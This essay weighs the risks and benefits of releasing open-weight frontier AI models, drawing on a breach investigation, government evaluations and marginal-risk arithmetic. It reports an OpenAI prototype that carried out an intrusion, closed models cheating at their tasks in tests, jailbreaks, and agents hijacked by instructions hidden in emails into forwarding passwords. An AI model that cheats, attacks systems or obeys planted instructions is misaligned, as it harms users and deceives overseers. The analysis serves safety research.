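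By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and was reconstructing it. The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and staff needed to know which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. They first tried hosted frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers.

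The staff used agents built on GLM-5.2 to work through the log and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. Because they ran the model themselves, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left the company.

Hugging Face says that a monitoring system, which also uses language models, flagged the breach, and that it used GLM-5.2 for the analysis afterwards. Later accounts slightly overstate GLM-5.2's role. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), for example, writes that Hugging Face used the model "to detect and respond to the breach".

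The incident proves that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct urgent and legitimate defence, and that an open-weight model can fill the gap. One case can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose and vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The events support that conclusion better than the much broader claim by its chief executive, Clem Delangue, who said in OpenAI's announcement that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively, with broad access to AI for every defender".

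An open-weight model was one possible remedy, and fuller access to a closed model was another. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. If Hugging Face had joined a month earlier, OpenAI's models might not have refused. But Hugging Face would still have had to send the stolen credentials and the attacker's commands to an outside company, and in this case that company's own models had carried out the attack.

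Trusted access can also do things that open release cannot. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that selected partners with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Everyone who runs the repaired software benefits, but companies outside the programme still cannot use the model to investigate a break-in.

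Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has AI specialists on staff and plenty of processors. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be good enough for companies without such hardware. The incident provides no evidence either way, though that question matters more to most defenders than how well GLM-5.2 performed.

Both sides of the dispute over open release can cite this incident. The intruders were closed OpenAI models, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent the harm. But OpenAI could switch off its prototype once it understood what had happened, which no developer can do with weights it has published. The incident gives no evidence on whether open-weight models help attackers, because none were involved in the attack.

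### Misuse and hijacking in CAISI's tests

The model that helped Hugging Face would presumably also help an intruder. CAISI tests models for two weaknesses. In misuse, the user asks for something harmful, sometimes with a "jailbreak", wording meant to get around the model's refusals. In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads, so an agent sorting an innocent user's inbox might start forwarding passwords.

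CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 could be hijacked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. The testers had 31 publicly known attacks and four harmful tasks for the hijacked agent to carry out. For each model, they picked the attacks that had worked best in a trial round. None of those attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The testers then used a program that keeps generating new attacks tailored to the model being tested. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This harder test covered only one harmful task, so the ranking is provisional.

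The results on misuse were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored those answers for detail, not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would have counted against the model.

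CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' filters on and the open-weight models with no added filters. The comparison fairly reflects what each kind of user would encounter, but it doesn't show that the open-weight models had worse safety training. CAISI calls its misuse results a lower bound because it left the open-weight models' safety training in place, and anyone who downloads a model can remove it.

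The gap looked much wider a year earlier. In 2025 CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. With a common jailbreak, the model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The American models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so the evaluation compared Chinese and American models more than open and closed ones. The contrast with GLM-5.2 suggests that developers can train an open-weight model to resist attacks fairly well, although the two evaluations differed too much for an exact comparison.

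UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, report in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3's safeguards against misuse did not stop it from attempting offensive work. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders. These figures compare the models' abilities, because the testers had switched off the American models' filters. A member of the public would also have had to get past those filters.

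The Straits Times reports that CAISI's September assessment ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it.

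The AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 with more recent hijacking figures. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 tries hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. But some closed models often cheated at their tasks in other tests. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

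Open release affects the two weaknesses differently. People who want to misuse an open-weight model will remove its safeguards if they can, so good safety training mainly stops those without the skill or patience to do that. Users worried about hijacking want to keep the protections, and can add filters or train the model to resist attacks better. But attackers can also practice on a downloaded copy as much as they like, with no company watching.

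Hijacking is a particular danger for defenders who follow Hugging Face's example. A model that analyses an intruder's log reads thousands of lines that the intruder wrote, and some of them could be instructions to the model. GLM-5.2 was a reasonable choice for this job because it did well on CAISI's test, whereas Nemotron would have been risky. Defenders who run an open-weight model have to do the vetting and monitoring that the seller of a closed model would do.

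## The case against releasing frontier weights

Opponents of releasing frontier weights can accept that GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face. They worry about what a stronger model might do in other hands, and their argument has four premises:

1. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.
2. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.
3. Some frontier capabilities could let a few people cause mass harm.
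4. Defences against that harm will not be ready in time.

If all four hold for a model, its developer should keep the weights private, at least until the defences catch up. The argument doesn't apply to models without dangerous capabilities, which are the great majority of the models people download.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, but he was concerned about a later period when several developers might be close to very advanced AI. If they all shared their code and research, he argued, none would have much of a lead, and a developer that paused for safety work could lose the race. He saw less of a problem with openness about safety methods and developers' goals.

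*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and many colleagues, puts more weight on misuse. It argues that some models developers would soon build might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and that developers could pursue many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access.

### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can look for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute. A developer that waits can still publish later, so when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, there is a reason to delay.

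A simple calculation shows how strong a reason it is. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, q the chance that a delay reveals the danger, H the harm from releasing it anyway, and B the benefit that users lose in each month of delay. A delay of t months is worthwhile if

p × q × H > B × t

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, testing has a 50% chance of finding the danger, the harm would be $100 billion, and each month's delay costs users $100 million. Testing would then prevent an expected $500 million of harm, which justifies a delay of up to five months. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a delay can make sense even if the model is probably safe. The case for delay ends once further testing stops finding anything. The irreversibility of release is therefore a much better argument for testing a model first than for never releasing it.

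Tests before release can also miss abilities that emerge later. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models in its study because it did not adapt its methods to them. Someone who has downloaded a model can spend years adapting their methods to it.

Withholding a model also does irreversible harm. A model released in December can't help a company that suffered a break-in in August. A closed developer can withdraw its model from everyone only if nobody has stolen the weights.

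Someone who has a copy of the weights may also lack the hardware to run them. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the setup Mozilla lists for serving Kimi K3 uses at least 64 processors, far more than the minimum needed to hold its files. A criminal without such hardware has to rent it or go through a hosting company, which could notice the misuse and close the account. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

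The irreversibility of a release matters more for some dangers than for others. A released model becomes less useful for cyberattacks as people repair the flaws it can exploit, but a working method for making a pathogen does not go out of date in the same way.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so developers should judge a release by what the model can do without them.

### Capabilities that could cause mass harm

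The evidence on biology is worrying but indirect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. These results don't measure whether a beginner could use a model to make a weapon.

@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, mentions the objection that the practical barriers to biological and nuclear weapons are much higher than those to software attacks. This is convincing for nuclear weapons, because a model cannot supply enriched uranium. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because part of the barrier is practical laboratory skill and models already help with troubleshooting.

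Researchers can measure cyber capabilities more directly, and in July the best open-weight model was still well short of the frontier. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a benchmark that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It records how far a model gets, from crashing V8 to making it run any code the attacker wants. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the best American models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

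By October that margin was less reassuring. Firefox is open source, so a security fix appears in its public code before users receive the update, and anyone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to build working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Attacks could become so cheap that criminals can run a great many at once, which is a greater danger than any single attack on a browser. RedMonk accepts that the falling cost of malware is a real risk. The premise about mass harm therefore has good support for cyberattacks, if "mass" means many victims and large losses. It rests more on judgement for biology, where the possible death toll is far higher.

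### How far behind are open-weight models?

Defenders can prepare if closed models reach a dangerous capability before open-weight models do. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw in February, and an open-weight model in June. Defenders with access to the closed model have four months to find the flaws, repair them and get users to install the repairs. If the lag were one month and the work took two, attackers would have a month to exploit the unrepaired flaws.

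AISI measured this lag for cyberattacks with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The easiest 18 suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. To calculate an open model's lag, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between their releases.

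GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

The second kind of test simulated attacks on whole networks, including the 32-step attack that the British and American testers later gave Kimi K3. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. A model with the hacking skills may also get stuck because it loses track of a long task. Together, the tests indicated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

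The open-weight models were also much cheaper. AISI estimates that one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, put the gap at about 4.4 months. Mozilla used data from METR, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of work for a human expert. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Being 4.4 months ahead therefore means that closed models can handle tasks

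2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as those that open-weight models can handle.

Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. Open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months if both rates continued, but this is a poor forecast because a single strong closed model can restore the lead. Mozilla itself writes that "the gap resets every release cycle".

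Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The report's estimate is still close to those of groups with no such stake. But Mozilla compared models on hosted services, so the figure applies to people who can use the largest open-weight models. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index of AI ability, and the best that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below.

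Other estimates depend a good deal on the test. CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier American models in general and cyber ability. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and a separate one for cyber tasks. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes the work of the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who always uses the same version of an index so that changes to it cannot distort the trend. He counts back from the date a model's weights came out to the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score.

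| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
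| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability on the day of release | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

The estimates all put the lag at a matter of months, but they disagree on whether it is shrinking. AISI found a clear drop in the lag for cyber ability, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four months the following May. In September, CAISI estimated GLM-5.3's lag in cyber ability at about four months, well below Epoch AI's estimate, so a two-month change between studies could come from the choice of tests alone.

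Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. It concluded that the public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But private benchmarks can underrate open-weight models, because hosting companies sometimes run the models badly.

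Raschka's figure for the lag is the shortest because he measures it on the day an open-weight model is released, and the lag then grows until the next open-weight release. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it was only 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the gap had reached 93 days, and Claude Fable 5.2 had moved well ahead of both models.

### Whether a few months are enough

The lag between closed and open-weight models helps only defenders who can use the stronger closed model and who act on what they find. Anthropic's partners found thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview, so a lead of a few months is useful. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on some attack tasks about five months later, so even a large jump did not extend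 the lag much beyond its usual length.

Clem Delangue of Hugging Face is more optimistic about the defenders. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Henry Papadatos of the AI-risk nonprofit SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the case. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

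Delangue's point holds best for software that updates itself, where one repair can protect millions of people within days. Papadatos is right about hospitals, which often run old equipment that they can't easily take out of service. The Firefox results add a problem that no lag between models can solve, because each new repair reveals a flaw and attackers can already download a model that exploits it. To address this, Firefox's developers would have to shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

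A lag of six months would achieve little against a new pathogen. Amodei's best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, and he says even that took several years. The premise that defences will come too late is therefore much stronger for biology than for cyberattacks, but the evidence for the capability is weaker, so at least one premise is still in doubt for each danger.

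### Amodei's position

Amodei set out his view of open-weight models in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026, three days after Nvidia published its letter supporting them. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

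He wants governments to do three other things:

- **Restrict chips.** The United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling. Amodei argues that China cannot produce enough chips of its own to build stronger models than America's.
- **Act against large-scale distillation.** Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it partly defeats the chip controls. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not past them.
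- **Require safety tests.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment here means whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Only the tests deal directly with the release of weights. The chip controls mainly address Amodei's fear of powerful AI in the hands of authoritarian governments, a danger that does not depend on open release. He agrees with Nvidia's letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but not that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

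Forlini reads the post as a subtle attempt to undermine the letter. One objection to the post's content follows from Amodei's own case against a ban on Chinese models. If criminals would ignore an American ban, they would also ignore an American testing requirement and download an untested model. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to be effective. He believes China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest, which is plausible, but until it does, compulsory tests would mainly bind American developers.

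Identical tests could also amount to a ban on the strongest open-weight models. A closed model could pass with its filters on, while an open-weight model of the same ability would have to pass without them because its users can leave them off. Amodei might reply that the risks are different and that the results should reflect this. But then whoever sets the pass mark decides whether open-weight models can exist at the frontier.

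The investor David Sacks made a broader complaint, accusing Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That fairly answers the claim that tests would ruin the industry, but it doesn't settle whether a particular test would treat open-weight models reasonably.

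Amodei also expects too much from the tests when he suggests they can settle whether wide access favours attackers or defenders. A test can show what a model can do, but who gains more from it depends partly on things outside the model, such as how fast hospitals install updates.

Models can at least be tested before their weights are released. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers published their first results on 23 July, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of cyber tests, and the results did not stop the release. According to @IT, the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally been getting longer, though increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety checks. Developers could use that time for fuller testing.

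The evidence on distillation is disputed. In June, Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it, according to Quartz (2026). In September, three American security agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data extracted from Claude Fable 5. Mozilla's report calls this allegation "asserted, and unshown".

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the hardest exploits. If that is right, training on a model's answers passes on its everyday abilities better than its most dangerous ones. Stopping distillation would then improve safety less than Amodei hopes, although it would still protect the American lead and Anthropic's business.

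### Filtering the training data

All these proposals assume that a dangerous capability is already in the weights. Developers could instead try to keep it out by removing the relevant material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology. They reasoned that teaching a finished model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so later fine-tuning can easily make it usable again, whereas a model that never learned the material would have to learn it from scratch.

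The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list based on scientific papers about dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
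2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which were really about the unwanted subjects. An article on hospital hygiene might mention pathogens and still be harmless.

The second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. For their strictest model, the researchers skipped that stage and removed every document the first stage flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the data.

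The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions were too easy to guess. Choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version of the test in which the model did not see the options side by side.

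In that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on roughly 300 million tokens about the removed subjects, whereas safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models also still lacked knowledge of harmful subjects after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of those subjects. This durability matters particularly for open-weight models, because a hospital that trains one on its own records could otherwise weaken the model's protections without meaning to.

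O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. When they gave filtered models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. They point out that a person who can find the right text could read it themselves. That is only partly reassuring, because a capable model could also explain and combine hundreds of papers.

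Ten thousand steps is not a high barrier for someone who already has the equipment. The researchers expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since the harmless test questions and accompanying papers alone cost more than $200,000 to assemble. That cost would deter most individuals but not a government.

The results may also not fully carry over to frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, and a larger model might infer missing facts from the biology it was trained on. The test models could not act as agents or hold a proper conversation, and the questions measured knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

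Filtering seems to work for facts but not for general behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn bad behaviour from almost any text, while precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents. If so, filtering will probably help less against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. Removing everything useful to a hacker would also make the model worse at programming.

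Amodei mentions another possible method, "modular training strategies", on which Anthropic has worked with the company AE Studio, and calls such research promising for the safety of open-weight models. Filtering is cheap, and O'Brien and colleagues have published their code and models. But developers have to do it before training, so it cannot fix models that people have already downloaded.

Filtering training data is also hard to reconcile with full openness. A developer that publishes all the text used to train a filtered model can still meet the strictest definition of open source AI. But if it also publishes the filter and the original collection, anyone can rerun the filter and identify exactly which documents it removed.

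## How much risk does a release add?

A model trained on filtered data can still help someone do harm, but so can a search engine or a chemistry textbook. To judge a release, a developer or a government needs to know how much risk it would add to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Researchers call this the marginal risk.

Both sides appeal to marginal risk because each can choose what to compare a release with. Supporters of openness compare a new model with the web, or with models that anyone can already download, and conclude that it adds little risk. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models are not inherently riskier than equally powerful closed ones. Opponents compare the new model with a closed one whose developer filters requests and bans abusers, and conclude that it adds a lot. Large developers also apply the idea to their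 closed models. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry group, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where AI is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

### Six steps for assessing a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to the misuse of open-weight models. It has six steps:

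1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk: how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

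Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. People had made fake sexual images of others with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older AI techniques. Open image models made this much easier because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, run them on a phone and remove the filters. Victims had already come forward. The researchers judged the marginal risk to be considerable and the defences poor.

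They rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low. Attackers and defenders had both long used such tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That rating is now out of date, since researchers have used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox's published fixes.

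Kapoor and colleagues then picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the six steps. Six of the seven were incomplete, and four offered no evidence of marginal risk at all:

- A study of biological weapons did not compare the model's answers with what people can find online, or consider controls on buying the materials.
- A study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write. It left out the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators, which is probably larger.
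- A study of personalised scam emails did not examine whether the emails would get past existing filters.
- Elizabeth Seger and colleagues' 2023 paper on highly capable models described AI-written malware only broadly and did not say who the attackers would be.

Only a study of computer-generated images of child abuse covered every step. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own whether open models increase the risk. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that release or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, but the group published its reasons for every rating, so readers can check them.

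Later researchers have tried to supply the missing comparisons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines "uplift" as how much better a non-expert can plan or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack with a model's help than with public tools alone. To measure this, researchers have to decide who counts as a non-expert, what the comparison group may look up and how big a difference matters.

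Identifying who could misuse an open-weight model is also difficult because less skilled attackers can use the work of more skilled ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI developer. Once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user can download it. An assessment that considers only what each group could do alone will therefore underestimate the risk.

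### A formula for added harm

The marginal risk of a release can be written as a subtraction:

added harm = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The calculation should include the benefits to defenders, because they lower the expected harm with the release. If they lower it below the expected harm without the release, the added risk is negative and the release makes people safer.

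Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year. One in five succeeds, and each success costs $10 million, so the expected harm is $2 billion. A new open-weight model makes attacks cheaper, and criminals now attempt 1,300. Defenders use the same model to find and repair flaws, which lowers the share of attacks that succeed. The result depends on how far it falls:

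| Attacks that succeed after the release | Expected harm | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no benefit to defenders) | $2.6 billion | +$600 million |
| 18% | $2.34 billion | +$340 million |
| 15% | $1.95 billion | −$50 million |
| 12% | $1.56 billion | −$440 million |

The sign changes at about 15.4%. More generally, if attacks rise by a fraction *a*, defenders must cut the success rate by *a* ÷ (1 + *a*) to keep the number of successful attacks the same. With 30% more attacks, that is a cut of about 23%.

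Nobody has measured either number for a real release, and the Hugging Face case shows only that defenders gain something. People who agree about all of a model's capabilities can therefore still disagree about whether to publish it.

The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The release might make a company with a good security team safer but leave a hospital with old equipment worse off. Rare disasters are a bigger problem. If the release in the example also added a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, expected harm would rise by $1 billion, more than twice the gain in the table's last row. No test can distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, so for biological weapons the result depends mostly on a guess about that probability.

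The formula leaves out benefits unrelated to safety, such as cheaper software or better research. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

If a rival will publish an equally capable model four months later anyway, a release only brings the harm forward by four months. In the row with $340 million of added harm a year, that comes to about $113 million. One developer can fairly make this argument, but its rivals can make it too.

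### The moving baseline

Suppose five developers each make a release that raises the existing risk by 10%. If the risk starts at 100, it rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and then 161. A rule that blocked only releases adding more than 15% would have allowed all five, even though together they raised the risk by 61%.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem in developers' safety policies. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it changes with every release. The policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

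Competition can make this worse. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Each company could then cite another's release as a reason to weaken its own protections.

When several developers run the same risk, the total can also be large even if each one adds little. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* describes a hypothetical in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, multiplied by 90%, which is about 89%. With only two developers it would be 86%, so each of the three could truthfully say that it adds about three percentage points. The figures are extreme, but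 the same arithmetic works for smaller risks.

The total risk does not have to rise. If better defences cut it by 10% after each release, five releases would leave it at about 95% of its starting level. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold. That check needs a fixed starting point, and someone other than the next developer planning a release should probably do it.

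### What to compare a release with

The choice of baseline depends on the decision at hand:

| Compared with | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing open-weight models | Deciding on one release today | The baseline rises with each release |
| Closed models of similar ability | Separating the effect of publishing weights from the effect of the ability itself | The result depends on how well the closed models' filters work |
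| A world without either | Judging whether the total risk is acceptable | Hard to measure now that so many people use AI |

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Its ExploitBench score was noticeably higher than GLM-5.2's but less than half the scores of the best American models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the testers' overall estimate of Kimi K3's ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it relied on that one benchmark.

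Whether a comparison leaves the filters on is equally important. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested models on cyber tasks that could serve attackers or defenders. The three open-weight models had threat scores of about 59% to 64%, while five of the seven closed models completed none of the risky stages. Of the 5,614 refusals recorded for the closed models, all but 28 came from the provider's filters or from a switch to another model. A comparison with the filters off would therefore miss most of the protection closed models offer.

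Those filters are unreliable, though. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 41.4% of the risky stages and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.6%. The open-weight models also did best at useful, safe work in the same comparison, so *CyberDualEval* is evidence for both the added attacks and the added defence in the formula.

A developer deciding whether to release a model can reasonably use the open-weight models already available as its baseline, because withholding its own model won't remove them. A government also needs to compare today's risk with that of a world without advanced AI, or it may never notice how far total risk has risen.

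### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI studied the marginal risk of its open-weight model gpt-oss before publishing the weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model would advance what AI could do in biology and cyberattacks, and how much and how easily an attacker could improve it after release. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. To estimate the worst case, they fine-tuned internal copies to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in both fields.

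They compared these copies with the closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by too little to rule out chance. In further tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

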